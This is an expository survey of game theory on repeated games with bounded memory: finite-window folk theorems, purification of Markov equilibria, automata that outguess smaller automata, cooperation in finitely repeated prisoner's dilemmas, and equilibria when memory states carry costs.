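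A punishment of fixed length avoids this problem. Mailath and Olszewski show that in a two-player game, patient players with a finite window can sustain any single outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them without randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma with a window of two rounds, a player cooperates if the window contains only mutual cooperation, only mutual defection, or mutual defection followed by mutual cooperation. Otherwise the player defects. (Mailath and Olszewski leave out the last of these cases, but without it punishment would resume one round after cooperation did.) A deviation then leads to exactly two rounds of mutual defection. The deviator gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so cooperation is at least as good when δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62.

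### Approximating equilibria that need unlimited memory

An equilibrium may be too complicated to play with any finite window of past rounds. With discounting, the players can still approximate it by following it for a fixed number of rounds and then forgetting the past. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, prove a similar result for games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do and pay only when they end. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game has an approximation in which the players eventually switch to memoryless strategies. Payoffs change very little, and no player can gain more than a chosen small amount by deviating.

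A discounted game can take this form if it ends after each round with probability 1 − δ and the players receive only their payoffs from the final round. The expected payment is then exactly the discounted payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, play after round n can change a player's payoff by at most 5δⁿ. Suppose the players follow an equilibrium for n rounds and then switch to any stationary strategies. The switch can raise the payoff from deviating by up to 5δⁿ and lower the payoff from not deviating by the same amount, so a deviation gains at most 10δⁿ. With δ = 0.9, this is below 0.1 after 44 rounds. Players who remember the last 44 rounds can carry out this plan, because they know the switch has not yet come while they have fewer than 44 rounds to remember.

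No algorithm can decide whether a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range, even for ten-player games that are certain to end. Henzinger and Thejaswini use the approximation to get round this. If small errors are acceptable, a finite horizon lets an algorithm find the answer in exponential time.

The memory this approximation needs grows with the players' patience, from 44 rounds at δ = 0.9 to 459 at δ = 0.99. Players who begin with grim trigger may also stop cooperating after the switch, because those rounds add so little to their discounted payoffs. The folk theorem for bounded memory avoids both problems, with exact equilibria whose memory does not depend on δ.

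### Why a long window is not enough for the folk theorem

Aumann suggested in 1981 that limited memory might reduce the huge number of equilibria that the folk theorem allows. According to *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011), in most cases it does not, though the usual strategies need changing. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two players in a prisoner's dilemma who take turns exploiting each other. In the standard version, each player averages a payoff of 2.5.

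Suppose Ann and Bob take turns exploiting each other as long as their window of M rounds shows perfect alternation, and otherwise both defect. This is a Nash equilibrium for patient players, but not a subgame-perfect one. If only the oldest round in the window breaks the pattern, and it is Ann's turn to exploit Bob, both are supposed to defect. But if Bob cooperates instead, the new round fits the pattern and the bad one drops out of the window. Bob gets 0 in this round but then averages 2.5 per round instead of 1.

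Changing the rule so that alternation resumes in this case creates the same problem when the two oldest rounds break the pattern. A player can then cooperate alone to reach a window with one bad round, from which alternation resumes. The same argument applies to three bad rounds, four and so on, until no punishment is left, however long the window is.

With three or more players, it can also be hard to tell who deviated. If two planned outcomes differ only in what Ann and Bob do, a deviation by Ann from one can look exactly like a deviation by Bob from the other. This cannot happen if any two planned outcomes differ in the moves of at least three players, for the same reason that a code whose words differ in at least three places can correct any single error. Sabourian (1998), in *Repeated Games with M-Period Bounded Memory (Pure Strategies)*, characterises the subgame-perfect equilibria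 of games without discounting in which players use pure strategies and have finitely many actions. He finds that the set of equilibria expands exponentially with the length of memory, but only polynomially with the number of action combinations. The number of possible windows grows in the same way, since r combinations over M rounds give rᴹ windows.

### Recording deviations in recent play

If players have a continuous range of actions, they can record the past in the action itself. For example, two firms that set prices to any number of decimal places could use the last digits to show which punishment is under way, with almost no effect on their profits. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) prove in *Repeated games with one-memory* that with such rich sets of actions, one round of memory is enough for the subgame-perfect folk theorem when players are patient. With more than two players, one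 round is also enough at any discount factor to approximate every payoff that players can enforce with strict incentives. Two-player games also require that the players have a common punishment.

When players have only finitely many actions, they cannot signal by adding extra digits to an action. In some of these games, one-round memory supports no efficient outcome, however patient the players are. With a longer memory, players can signal with a sequence of moves instead. The 2011 construction gives the following cycle for the standard prisoner's dilemma.

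| Round of the cycle | Ann | Bob | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

Two rounds of mutual cooperation signal that a cycle has begun. The players can then ignore everything before the signal and continue the cycle as long as later moves fit. If the moves don't fit, both defect until the window contains only mutual defection, and then they restart the cycle. A window of six rounds is enough, and for δ close to 1 the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player averages 2.4. Longer cycles with more rounds of exploitation bring the average arbitrarily close to 2.5, but they require longer windows.

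During a punishment, neither player can fake the signal, because mutual cooperation requires both players. Round 3 prevents faking during normal play. Without it, Ann's turn to exploit Bob would come straight after the signal, and she could cooperate instead. The window would again end with two rounds of mutual cooperation, which Bob would mistake for a new signal. Ann could do this forever and average 3. A single round of mutual cooperation would not work as a signal, since Ann could produce it by cooperating when she is supposed to exploit Bob.

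With more players, the signal must also show whom to punish. Barlo and colleagues use two action combinations that differ in every player's action, and signal by how many times in a row one of them is played. With three players, runs of two, three and four signal the punishments of players 1, 2 and 3, a run of five signals normal play, and runs of six to eight signal the rewards that follow a punishment. If a player tries to disrupt the signal for its own punishment, the others complete the signal anyway and lengthen the punishment for each disruption.

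Their theorem covers every two-player game in which both players can get more than their minimum, the lowest payoff that opponents can enforce without randomising. It also covers games with more players if the possible payoffs vary in enough directions for the players to punish one person without punishing everyone. For any margin of error, a single memory length M works for all payoffs above the players' minimums and for all sufficiently patient players. Barlo and colleagues later extended the result to the lower minimum that opponents can enforce by randomising.

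### Scheduled announcements

Mailath and Olszewski let players use the date, which makes it easier to separate signals from ordinary play. In their simplest construction, every T-th round is an announcement. Suppose the players in the standard prisoner's dilemma alternate for ten rounds and then both cooperate in the eleventh. If anyone deviates, both defect for the rest of the block, including the announcement round, and after a defection in that round they defect throughout the next block. No player can end the punishment alone, because both must cooperate in the announcement round to end it.

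The threat is as permanent as in grim trigger, but the players renew it every eleven rounds and never need to remember more than that. Each player's average payoff is 28/11, or about 2.55. This method works for any number of players, as long as the payoffs exceed those of a strict equilibrium of the stage game, one in which any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. To cover the remaining payoffs in the folk theorem, Mailath and Olszewski assume at least three players and use announcement phases of 2n + 1 rounds for n players. In each round of a phase, the players use their moves to answer yes or no to one possible description of what should happen next.

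| Work | Actions | What players remember | Can they use the date? | How they avoid confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabourian, 1998 | Finite | Last M rounds | No | Outcomes that differ in at least three players' moves |
| Barlo and colleagues, 2009 | Rich | Last round | No | Small changes in the last action |
| Barlo and colleagues, 2011 | Finite | Last M rounds | No | Signals that start each path |
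| Mailath and Olszewski, 2008 | Finite | Last L rounds | Yes | Announcements at fixed dates |

Barlo and colleagues do not let strategies depend on the date, because it grows without limit. Mailath and Olszewski instead want equilibria that survive when players observe slightly different versions of the same events. Strict equilibria with bounded recall do survive, even if they use the date.

All four works assume that players see each other's moves accurately. Barlo and colleagues cite a study by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota of a prisoner's dilemma in which players see only an imperfect public signal. For some parameters, if both players always act alike and have finite memory, the only equilibrium is constant defection, even though unlimited memory allows others.

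### When small payoff shocks make memory useless

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, reach almost the opposite conclusion for games in which only one player moves at a time. They assume that every player, except possibly one, sees only a limited stretch of the past. They also add a small random amount to each player's payoff from each action. This amount changes every round, and only that player sees it. Every equilibrium is then Markov, meaning that past play affects behaviour only through the current state of the game.

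An equilibrium of the original game is "purifiable" if equilibria of games with small payoff shocks approach it as the shocks shrink. The term comes from John Harsanyi's idea that a player who seems to randomise may be responding to small private differences in payoffs. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with sequential moves and finite memory, only Markov equilibria are purifiable.

They illustrate this with a chain store that faces a new potential competitor each round. The competitor knows only what happened in the previous round and cares only about the current one. If it enters the market, the store can accommodate or fight it. The table gives one set of payoffs that fits their example.

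| Outcome | Competitor's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store accommodates | 1 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | −1 | −1 |

Without shocks, the store can keep competitors out. It fights any entry with probability 1/2, so competitors are indifferent between entering and staying out. They stay out unless the store accommodated someone in the previous round, in which case they enter with probability 1/(2δ), or 5/9 when δ = 0.9. This probability makes the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating, because its loss from fighting now equals its gain from deterring the next competitor.

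Shocks remove this equilibrium. When the store decides whether to fight in round t, the next competitor will see only the result of round t, so what happened in round t − 1 has no effect on the store's future. With shocks, the store almost always has a single best action, which must therefore be the same whatever happened in round t − 1. The competitor in round t can work this out, so it has no reason to respond to round t − 1 either. Fighting then deters nobody, and when the shocks are small, the store always accommodates and competitors always enter.

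The general proof repeats this reasoning for longer memories. If an event doesn't affect the current state, the last player who can remember it has nothing to gain from responding to it, since nobody later will. The player before that therefore has no reason to respond either, and so on back to the event itself. An earlier version, by Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2010), applies the argument to players who remember everything but choose strategies with bounded recall.

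This argument fails when players move simultaneously. When two players in the standard prisoner's dilemma use the one-round version of grim trigger, each defects after a defection because the other is defecting in the same round. Cooperating alone would lower a player's payoff by 1, more than a small shock can offset. If δ is above 1/2, each also strictly prefers to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation. The strategies therefore survive small shocks even though they depend on past play. Bhaskar and colleagues note that Mailath and Olszewski's equilibria survive for the same reason, so the two results are compatible.

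Finite memory and private shocks matter as much as the order of moves. Without shocks, the chain store can deter entry as described. With shocks but unlimited memory, the same equilibrium is purifiable, because each competitor's behaviour can depend slightly on the whole past, which gives earlier competitors a reason to let their behaviour depend on the past too.

Players must also remember each round separately. Bhaskar and colleagues give an example in which each generation can pay 1 to give the previous generation 2, and sees only how many of the last two generations gave. In one equilibrium, everyone gives when the count is two and nobody gives otherwise. When the count is one, a player who believes that the most recent generation did not give has no reason to give, since the next count cannot reach two. A player who knew that only the earlier generation had failed to give would want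 to give and bring the count back to two. The equilibrium holds because players cannot tell these cases apart, so here less information allows more cooperation.

Players can cooperate in a Markov equilibrium. If players in a prisoner's dilemma change their moves at different times, the other player's current move is part of the state, so a player can respond to it without any memory. For some payoffs and discount factors, this is enough to sustain cooperation, provided that the players return to it at random after a breakdown.

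Shocks may also eliminate some equilibria of games with simultaneous moves, especially those in which players are indifferent among their actions, as with equalizers. Bhaskar and colleagues studied one family of such equilibria, due to Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki. They report that equilibria with unlimited memory approach this family as the shocks shrink, but equilibria with one round of memory do not. They left open whether a longer but finite memory would be enough.

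## Equilibria that exist only because memory is capped

A cap on the number of states leaves only finitely many deterministic machines. A game in which each player draws one of these machines at random before play is therefore finite, and by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium. But this may no longer be an equilibrium if one player gets more memory, because the best response to a randomly drawn machine can need more states than any machine the opponent might draw.

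In repeated matching pennies with one-state machines, it is an equilibrium for each player to toss a fair coin once to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". Against this strategy, a player with two states could win every round after the first.

### How large a machine must be to outguess a smaller one

The guesser is the player who wins by matching, and the hider is the other player. The hider may use n states and the guesser m, where m is larger. One extra state was enough to win when n was 1, but the extra memory needed grows very quickly with n. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that in every two-player zero-sum game, if both machines grow and (ln m)/n shrinks to zero, the value of the capped game approaches the value of the one-round game, which is 0 here. A guesser with n² or even n¹⁰⁰ states therefore has almost no advantage once n is large.

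The proof gives the hider a simple way to stay unpredictable. Before play, the hider tosses a coin n times, and then repeats the resulting sequence for ever, which takes n states. Now consider the guesser's machine at the start of a repetition. From any given state, each guess depends only on that state and on the tosses already shown in this repetition, so it is right with probability 1/2. The chance that more than a share 1/2 + ε of the n guesses are right is at most e^(−2ε²n). The guesser has seen the whole sequence before, but all it has kept is its current state, and there are only m states. The chance that any of them leads to such a good run is at most

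m e^(−2ε²n),

which shrinks to zero unless m grows exponentially with n. If the hider has 1,000 states and the guesser a million, the guesser averages at most about 0.20 per round. If the hider has 10,000 and the guesser 100 million, the limit falls to about 0.07.

A machine exponentially larger than the hider's does win. Ben-Porath constructs a deterministic one that identifies the hider's machine from its moves and then predicts every later move. It needs separate states for every machine the hider might have, or about 10²⁴ states against a ten-state hider. Neyman gives a much smaller machine that guesses at random until its guesses consistently match the hider's moves.

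This machine consists of many blocks of n states. Each block contains a list of n predictions, which the guesser draws by coin tosses before play and then uses in order. After a wrong prediction, the guesser moves to the next block. As long as the predictions are right, the guesser's moves equal the hider's, so the hider's current state alone determines its next one. The hider has only n states, so after n right predictions it must have returned to a state from earlier in the block. If the guesser then returns to the matching point in its list, both players repeat the same moves forever and the guesser wins every round. The guesser also picks this point at random beforehand, so each block succeeds with probability at least 1/(n2ⁿ).

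Against a ten-state hider, this probability is 1 in 10,240. With 51,200 blocks, or 512,000 states, the guesser locks on with probability above 99 per cent.

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that a guesser that tolerates a few wrong predictions can do almost as well with slightly fewer than 2ⁿ states. There are about 2⁷⁸ ways for a list of 1,000 predictions to be wrong in at most ten places, so the guesser can expect to find an acceptable list after far fewer attempts.

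They also find how many states the guesser needs to predict nearly every move. A guesser with m states can hold at most log₂ m bits of information about the hider's n coin tosses, so one with 2^(n/2) states has at most half a bit per toss. To be wrong in only a share e of rounds, the guesser needs at least 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits per toss, so with half a bit it can be right at most 89 per cent of the time. The table gives the guesser's long-run average when n is large.

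| Guesser's states | Guesser's average |
|---|---|
| Any fixed power of n | Close to 0 |
| 2^(n/2) | At most 0.78 |
| 1.999ⁿ | Close to 1, but always below it by some fixed margin |
| 2.001ⁿ | Approaches 1 |

Nobody has worked out the exact value for every rate of exponential growth. Neyman conjectured that the value changes continuously with the rate, except for at most one jump. Neyman and Spencer showed that there is no jump at 2ⁿ.

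The guesser also needs enough rounds. An unlimited guesser could list every n-state machine that fits the hider's moves so far, and guess whatever most of them would play next. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half the list. Since there are about 10²³ ten-state machines, the guesser makes at most 76 mistakes against any of them. In general, the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to n log n. Neyman and Okada (2000) proved in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* that an unlimited player wins almost every round against a limited one if the game is much longer than n log n rounds. In 2008, it was still a conjecture that shorter games protect the limited player completely.

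These results also determine how severely players can punish each other in games that are not zero-sum. Ben-Porath shows that as two players' machines grow, the equilibrium payoffs of the capped infinitely repeated game approach those of the folk theorem, provided neither machine is exponentially larger than the other. If one machine is exponentially larger, its player can hold the other player's payoff down to what the other could secure if it had to reveal each move in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma this limit on punishment is the same whether or not one machine is exponentially larger, because a player who always defects secures 1 either way.

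### The same contest between windows

In 1988, Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result for players with finite windows. If the hider remembers n rounds and the guesser remembers m, the value again approaches that of the one-round game as (ln m)/n goes to zero. This does not follow directly from Ben-Porath's theorem, because a window of m rounds can have 4ᵐ different contents, which is exponential in n even when m equals n.

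In Neyman's proof, the hider repeats a much longer random sequence, for example one of m² tosses. The hider can't count its position in the sequence, but it can find its place from its own last n moves as long as no stretch of n moves occurs twice. Suppose the hider remembers 100 rounds, the guesser remembers 1,000, and the sequence has a million tosses. The chance that some stretch of 100 moves occurs twice is below 10⁻¹⁷. The guesser's window has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, or about e¹³⁸⁶, but the chance that any given one leads the guesser to guess more than 53 per cent of the million tosses correctly is at most e⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. Almost certainly none does, so the guesser averages at most about 0.06 even with ten times the hider's memory.

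If the hider remembers n rounds, a guesser with an exponentially longer memory of m rounds can predict the hider's moves. The guesser finds an earlier occasion when the last n rounds were the same as now, and expects the hider to do what it did then. Within any m − n consecutive rounds, the guesser makes at most one mistake for each of the 4ⁿ possible n-round histories. If the hider remembers two rounds, there are 16 such histories, so a guesser who remembers 1,602 rounds is right at least 99 per cent of the time. *The Strategic Value of Recall* (Peretz, 2007) gives an explicit formula for the value of large zero-sum games of this kind, in terms of the stage game, the number of rounds and how many rounds each player remembers.

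### Cooperating when the last round is known

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, but only if the players can count the rounds. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and each player's machine may have at most 99 states. The payoffs per round are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player who defects while the other cooperates. If both players use grim trigger, which needs only two states, they cooperate throughout. Grim trigger cooperates until the other machine defects, so a machine that cooperates for the first 99 rounds must return in round 100 to a state it has already used, and it cooperates again. The latest possible first defection is therefore in round 99, which gives 5 + 1 in the last two rounds, the same total as the 3 + 3 from cooperating. Defecting earlier gives less. With one more state, a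 player could wait until round 100 to defect and gain 2, so the equilibrium would fail.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the general result that cooperation is an equilibrium if the machines have at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds. The University of Illinois course slides *Rationality and Complexity* claim that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium under the same condition. This is correct if a lone defector gets 4, as in much of this literature, but not if it gets 5, as in the standard version. In a 100-round game with the standard payoffs, a machine with 98 states can cooperate for 97 rounds, defect in round 98, cooperate in round 99 and defect again in round 100. Against tit-for-tat, this gives 5 + 0 + 5 in the last three rounds, 1 more than cooperating.

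Limiting one player's memory is enough to create such an equilibrium. Suppose Ann's machine may have at most 97 states and Bob's memory is unlimited. Ann uses grim trigger. Bob cooperates through round 99 and defects in round 100, but if Ann defects earlier, he defects from then on. Bob gets 302, the most anyone can get against grim trigger. Ann gets 297. She would do better by defecting in round 98 or 99, but her machine can't count that far. The best deviation it can carry out is to defect in round 97, which gives her only 296.

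Cooperation is harder to sustain if the players have more states than there are rounds. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) summarises results proved by Neyman in 1985 and by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis in 1994. The table gives their bounds for a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds and includes the simple case above. The two middle rows require T to be large.

| Number of states | Equilibrium payoffs per round |
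|---|---|
| Both players have from 2 to T − 1 | 3 for each player is possible |
| Both players have from T^(1/k) to Tᵏ | More than 3 − 1/k for each player is possible |
| At least one player has fewer than 2^(cT), where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)) | More than 3 − ε for each player is possible |
| Both players have at least 2^(T − 1) | Only 1 for each player |

A machine with 2^(T − 1) states can play any strategy in the T-round game, so a cap of that size excludes nothing and backward induction applies in full. The theorem's bounds are lower but still very large. For an average payoff above 2.9, c is about 0.0076, so if a game of 10,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply, one player's machine can have nearly 2⁷⁶ states.

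Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) extends this to a folk theorem for two-player games with a known end. If both machines have at least as many states as there are rounds, and the size of one grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full set of stage-game payoffs that give each player at least its minimum. In a long prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs include unequal ones, such as 3.5 for Ann and 2.25 for Bob. According to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson showed that cooperation also survives in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players use Turing machines of limited size.

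### Filling the memory that players would use to count

When the machines are large enough to count the rounds, the players can still cooperate if the equilibrium gives them something else to remember. In Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's construction, each player first plays a random sequence of d moves, which the Illinois slides call a "business card". The players then spend another d rounds evening out their scores, because otherwise they would choose cards full of defections. They can do this, for example, by each playing the opposite of their own card.

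For the rest of the game, the players alternate between cooperating for a long stretch and proving that they still remember both cards. To prove it, they go through the cards position by position, both cooperating where the cards match and both defecting where they differ. Because they always make the same move, neither exploits the other during the proof. If either player departs from the plan, the other defects from then on.

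Suppose each card has 10 moves, the players cooperate for 1,000 rounds in each loop, and the game has 100 loops. To remember the other player's card while keeping its place in the loop, a machine needs a separate set of 1,010 states for each of the 1,024 possible cards. This takes just over a million states, about ten times the number of rounds in the game. The players' average payoff is about 2.99 per round.

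A player with no spare states cannot profit by counting the loops. Counting all 100 loops after one particular card takes 100 sets of states for that card instead of one, so the machine has to give up the sets for 99 other cards. The player gains at most 2 from this, and only if it meets the favoured card, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. It has almost a 10 per cent chance of meeting one of the 99 cards whose states it gave up, and then it fails the first proof and loses about 2 per round for some 100,000 rounds. The cards must be random for this to work, because if the card were known in advance, the machine would need states only for that one.

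The task also has to use almost all of each machine's states. With 100,000 spare states, a tenth of the total, a player could count the loops for one card without forgetting any of the others, and would gain by it. The players therefore have to know each other's limits quite precisely and choose the lengths of the cards and loops to match. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, call the result fragile because a larger machine can earn more. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* regards "exhausting" the machine this way as the main drawback of explaining cooperation by automata. Nobody would expect two firms to exchange random codes to use up each other's memory. The simple equilibrium in grim trigger is more natural, but it requires machines with fewer states than there are rounds.

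### Common interests and forgetful opponents

In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, limits on memory add good equilibria. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) uses short memory to remove bad equilibria from games of common interest, in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In the ordinary repeated game, it is an equilibrium for both players always to choose B, because neither gains by switching to A alone.

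Aumann and Sorin leave the players' own memory uncapped, but assume each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is following a fixed strategy with bounded recall instead of maximising its payoff. They prove that the repeated game then has an equilibrium in pure strategies, and that all such equilibria give payoffs close to the best outcome.

The example suggests why. Suppose both players are supposed to choose B in every round, but Ann chooses A. Bob knows that a maximising Ann would have chosen B, so he concludes that she is following one of the fixed strategies. If she keeps choosing A, he will want to find out whether she will continue when he chooses A too. According to Neyman, the fixed strategies in Aumann and Sorin's work depend only on the other player's recent moves, so they cannot punish a move forever, as grim trigger does. Bob can therefore try A without lasting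 loss, and eventually he chooses A as well. Ann can foresee this, so she gains by abandoning B. If Bob thought that Ann might be using a strategy with permanent punishment, trying A could be too risky for him.

### Secret coordination against a third player

With three players, a cap on memory can also change how severely two of them can punish the third. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails, and Carol loses 1 if all three choices match and nothing otherwise. If Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin, Carol averages −1/4 whatever she does. If they could secretly share one coin toss and both play its result, she would average −1/2. They can't do this when everyone has unlimited memory and no outside signal, because Carol sees everything they see, so their next moves are independent from her point of view. If memory is limited, Ann and Bob may be able to base their moves on something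 that Carol can't remember or compute.

The easiest case is when Carol has the smallest machine. Ann and Bob can then follow a fixed sequence of identical moves that is too complicated for any machine of her size to predict. Neyman proves by counting that such sequences exist. Carol could use about 10²³ ten-state machines against identical moves, each with ten possible starting states. The chance that a given machine and starting state predict more than 55 per cent of 12,000 coin tosses is at most e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. These chances add up to less than 1, so some sequence of 12,000 moves must hold Carol's average to −0.45 or less whichever machine she uses. Ann and Bob need 12,000 states each to play it.

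If Carol's machine is larger than Ann's but far smaller than Bob's, Ann can draw a random sequence of N moves and repeat it. Bob records the sequence the first time and then coordinates his moves with it. This takes him about N × 2ᴺ states, because he must be able to record any sequence Ann might have drawn. Carol sees the same moves, but if she has far fewer than 2ᴺ states, she cannot remember enough of them to predict the rest.

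This coordination can create new equilibria. In one of Neyman's examples, two players can hold the third to a payoff of 5 if they randomise independently, but to 4 if they coordinate. No equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game can give each player 4, since the third player could secure 5. In the capped game, a payoff of 4 for each player becomes possible, at least approximately, if the machines' sizes are suitably unequal.

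Ann and Bob can sometimes coordinate even when Carol has the longest memory. Suppose Ann and Bob each remember k rounds. *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (Peretz, 2013) showed that they can play an approximately random sequence of 2k shared coin tosses and repeat it. If Carol were only an observer and remembered fewer than 2k rounds, each move would look to her like a new toss of a shared coin. A rough count suggests how two players who draw their strategies independently can do this. After any given window of k rounds, their moves agree for the next 2k rounds with probability 2^(−2k). There are 4ᵏ, or 2^(2k), possible windows of their moves, so they can expect about one of them to lead to such a run.

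Carol also makes moves of her own, and she can use them to record what she has seen. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, take this into account and find a limit on how far Ann and Bob can coordinate. Since they draw their strategies independently, only the window of k rounds that they share can connect their later moves, and the information in it is proportional to k. Spread over the m rounds that Carol remembers, this allows an amount of coordination per round proportional to k/m. In this game, Carol can therefore secure at least

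−1/4 − 2√(2.08 k/m),

apart from an error that vanishes as the windows grow. If her window is 10,000 times as long as theirs, she loses at most 0.03 more per round than she would if they could not coordinate at all.

Carol has to use her longer memory carefully, because Ann and Bob also see her moves and might use them to coordinate. Bavly and Peretz divide the game into blocks about as long as her memory. Before play, she draws many one-block plans at random from a distribution that does well on average whatever Ann and Bob remember at the start of the block. She uses the plans in turn and marks the start of each block with a fixed pattern of moves so she can find her place.

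This result is close to the best possible. If m grows even slightly faster than k, Ann and Bob eventually lose the ability to coordinate. But Peretz had shown that making Carol's window longer by a fixed factor, however large, is not always enough to stop them. For any such factor, one can take a three-player game and give Ann enough copies of one of her actions, all with the same payoffs as the original. Choosing among the copies gives Ann and Bob more ways to coordinate, and they can again punish Carol almost as if they shared a coin. For automata, the corresponding limit depends on the logarithms of their sizes, so Carol's number of states has to grow faster than any fixed power of the others'.

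### When more memory creates or destroys an equilibrium

*Memory Requirements in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Feinstein and Kupferman, 2026) studies how memory limits affect games where players move a token around a graph. A designer controls one player, the system, and the other players make up its environment. The designer wants an equilibrium in which the system achieves its goal and no environment player gains by deviating.

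In one example, only the environment player makes choices. It first moves the token either to place A, where the token stays forever, or to a junction. From the junction it can send the token to B or C. The token then returns to the junction, and the player chooses again.

| System's goal | Environment player's goal | Without memory | With two memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit B infinitely often | Visit A or C infinitely often | No suitable equilibrium | The player alternates between B and C |
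| Reach A | Visit both B and C infinitely often | The player goes to A | No suitable equilibrium |

In the first game, a player without memory must always make the same choice at the junction. If it always chooses C, the system fails. If it always chooses B, the player fails and would rather have gone to A. With two memory states, it can alternate between B and C and satisfy both goals. In the second game, a player without memory cannot achieve its own goal, so it has no reason to avoid A. With two memory states, it can visit both B and C, so it refuses to go to A.

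The second game relies on a goal that requires memory. Feinstein and Kupferman prove that giving the environment more memory cannot prevent a suitable equilibrium if each environment player only wants the token to visit some set of places, either once or infinitely often, and only one player deviates at a time. But the system may need a new strategy that punishes anyone who departs from the agreed path, because an environment player with more memory might exploit the original one.

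If environment players can deviate together, more memory can do harm even when their individual goals are this simple. Suppose one player wants infinitely many visits to B, another wants infinitely many visits to C, and the token can reach the junction only if both cooperate. The first player controls the junction and, without memory, can satisfy only one of the two goals. No joint deviation then benefits both players, so the token can go to A in equilibrium. With two memory states, the first player can alternate between B and C, so both players gain by deviating together, and no equilibrium that resists joint deviations achieves the system's goal.

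Memory also lets players punish the right person. Another of Feinstein and Kupferman's games has k players, and any environment player who leaves the agreed path passes the token to another, who must punish the deviator. The punisher has to remember who sent the token, so every environment player needs k − 2 memory states. If groups can deviate together, the players may have to remember which group deviated. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with k, and in some games so does the memory players need.

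## Equilibria when every memory state has a cost

A cap forbids machines above a certain size but attaches no cost to the rest. In Rubinstein's 1986 model, players may use a machine of any finite size, but each state has a tiny cost in every round, whether or not play ever reaches it. The cost only breaks ties between machines. A player wants the highest possible long-run average payoff and, among the machines that achieve it, prefers the one with the fewest states. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

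When memory states have no cost, players restricted to finite machines can still support any outcome that the folk theorem allows, provided it comes from a repeating cycle. Any cost per state, however small, removes most of these equilibria.

### Why grim trigger and tit-for-tat fail

Rubinstein's stage game is the donation game. Two players who use grim trigger cooperate in every round and average 2 each, and no machine gets a higher average against grim trigger. But because play never reaches the punishing state, either player can get the same 2 from a one-state machine that always cooperates. Two grim triggers are therefore not an equilibrium when every state has a cost. The same is true of two tit-for-tat machines, which never enter the hostile state.

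In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, Rubinstein (2018) describes how the players might cycle through strategies. If both always cooperate, either can gain by always defecting, which takes no extra states. They can adopt grim trigger to prevent this, but eventually one of them notices that the punishing state is unnecessary and drops it, and the other can then defect without being punished.

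A punishing state is worth keeping if play has to pass through it. The machine below starts in one.

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showoff | Defect | Showoff | Cooperative |
| Cooperative | Cooperate | Cooperative | Showoff |

Two players who use this machine defect in round 1 and then cooperate forever, averaging 2 each. Neither can do as well with a one-state machine. Always cooperating averages −1, because the other machine stays in Showoff until its opponent defects. Always defecting earns 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium even with the fee.

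In the standard prisoner's dilemma, one round of showing off is not enough to sustain the equilibrium. A player who always defected would get 1 and 5 in turn, averaging 3, which is the same payoff as cooperating but takes only one state. Adding a second Showoff state lowers the average from always defecting to 7/3, and the pair is an equilibrium again.

### Machines that must stay optimal

Showoff is useful only in round 1. If the players could replace their machines during play, each would drop Showoff in round 2. Rubinstein therefore uses a stronger solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium. It requires that at the start of every round that play reaches, neither player can do better by switching to a different machine, given the current state of the other player's machine. In such an equilibrium, every state must recur infinitely often. Rubinstein compares the states to institutions and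 human abilities, which tend to decay if nobody uses them regularly.

Permanent cooperation cannot be the outcome of a semi-perfect equilibrium. Once both players cooperate in every round, each can replace its machine with a single cooperating state. But a machine with one state cannot punish, so the other player would defect.

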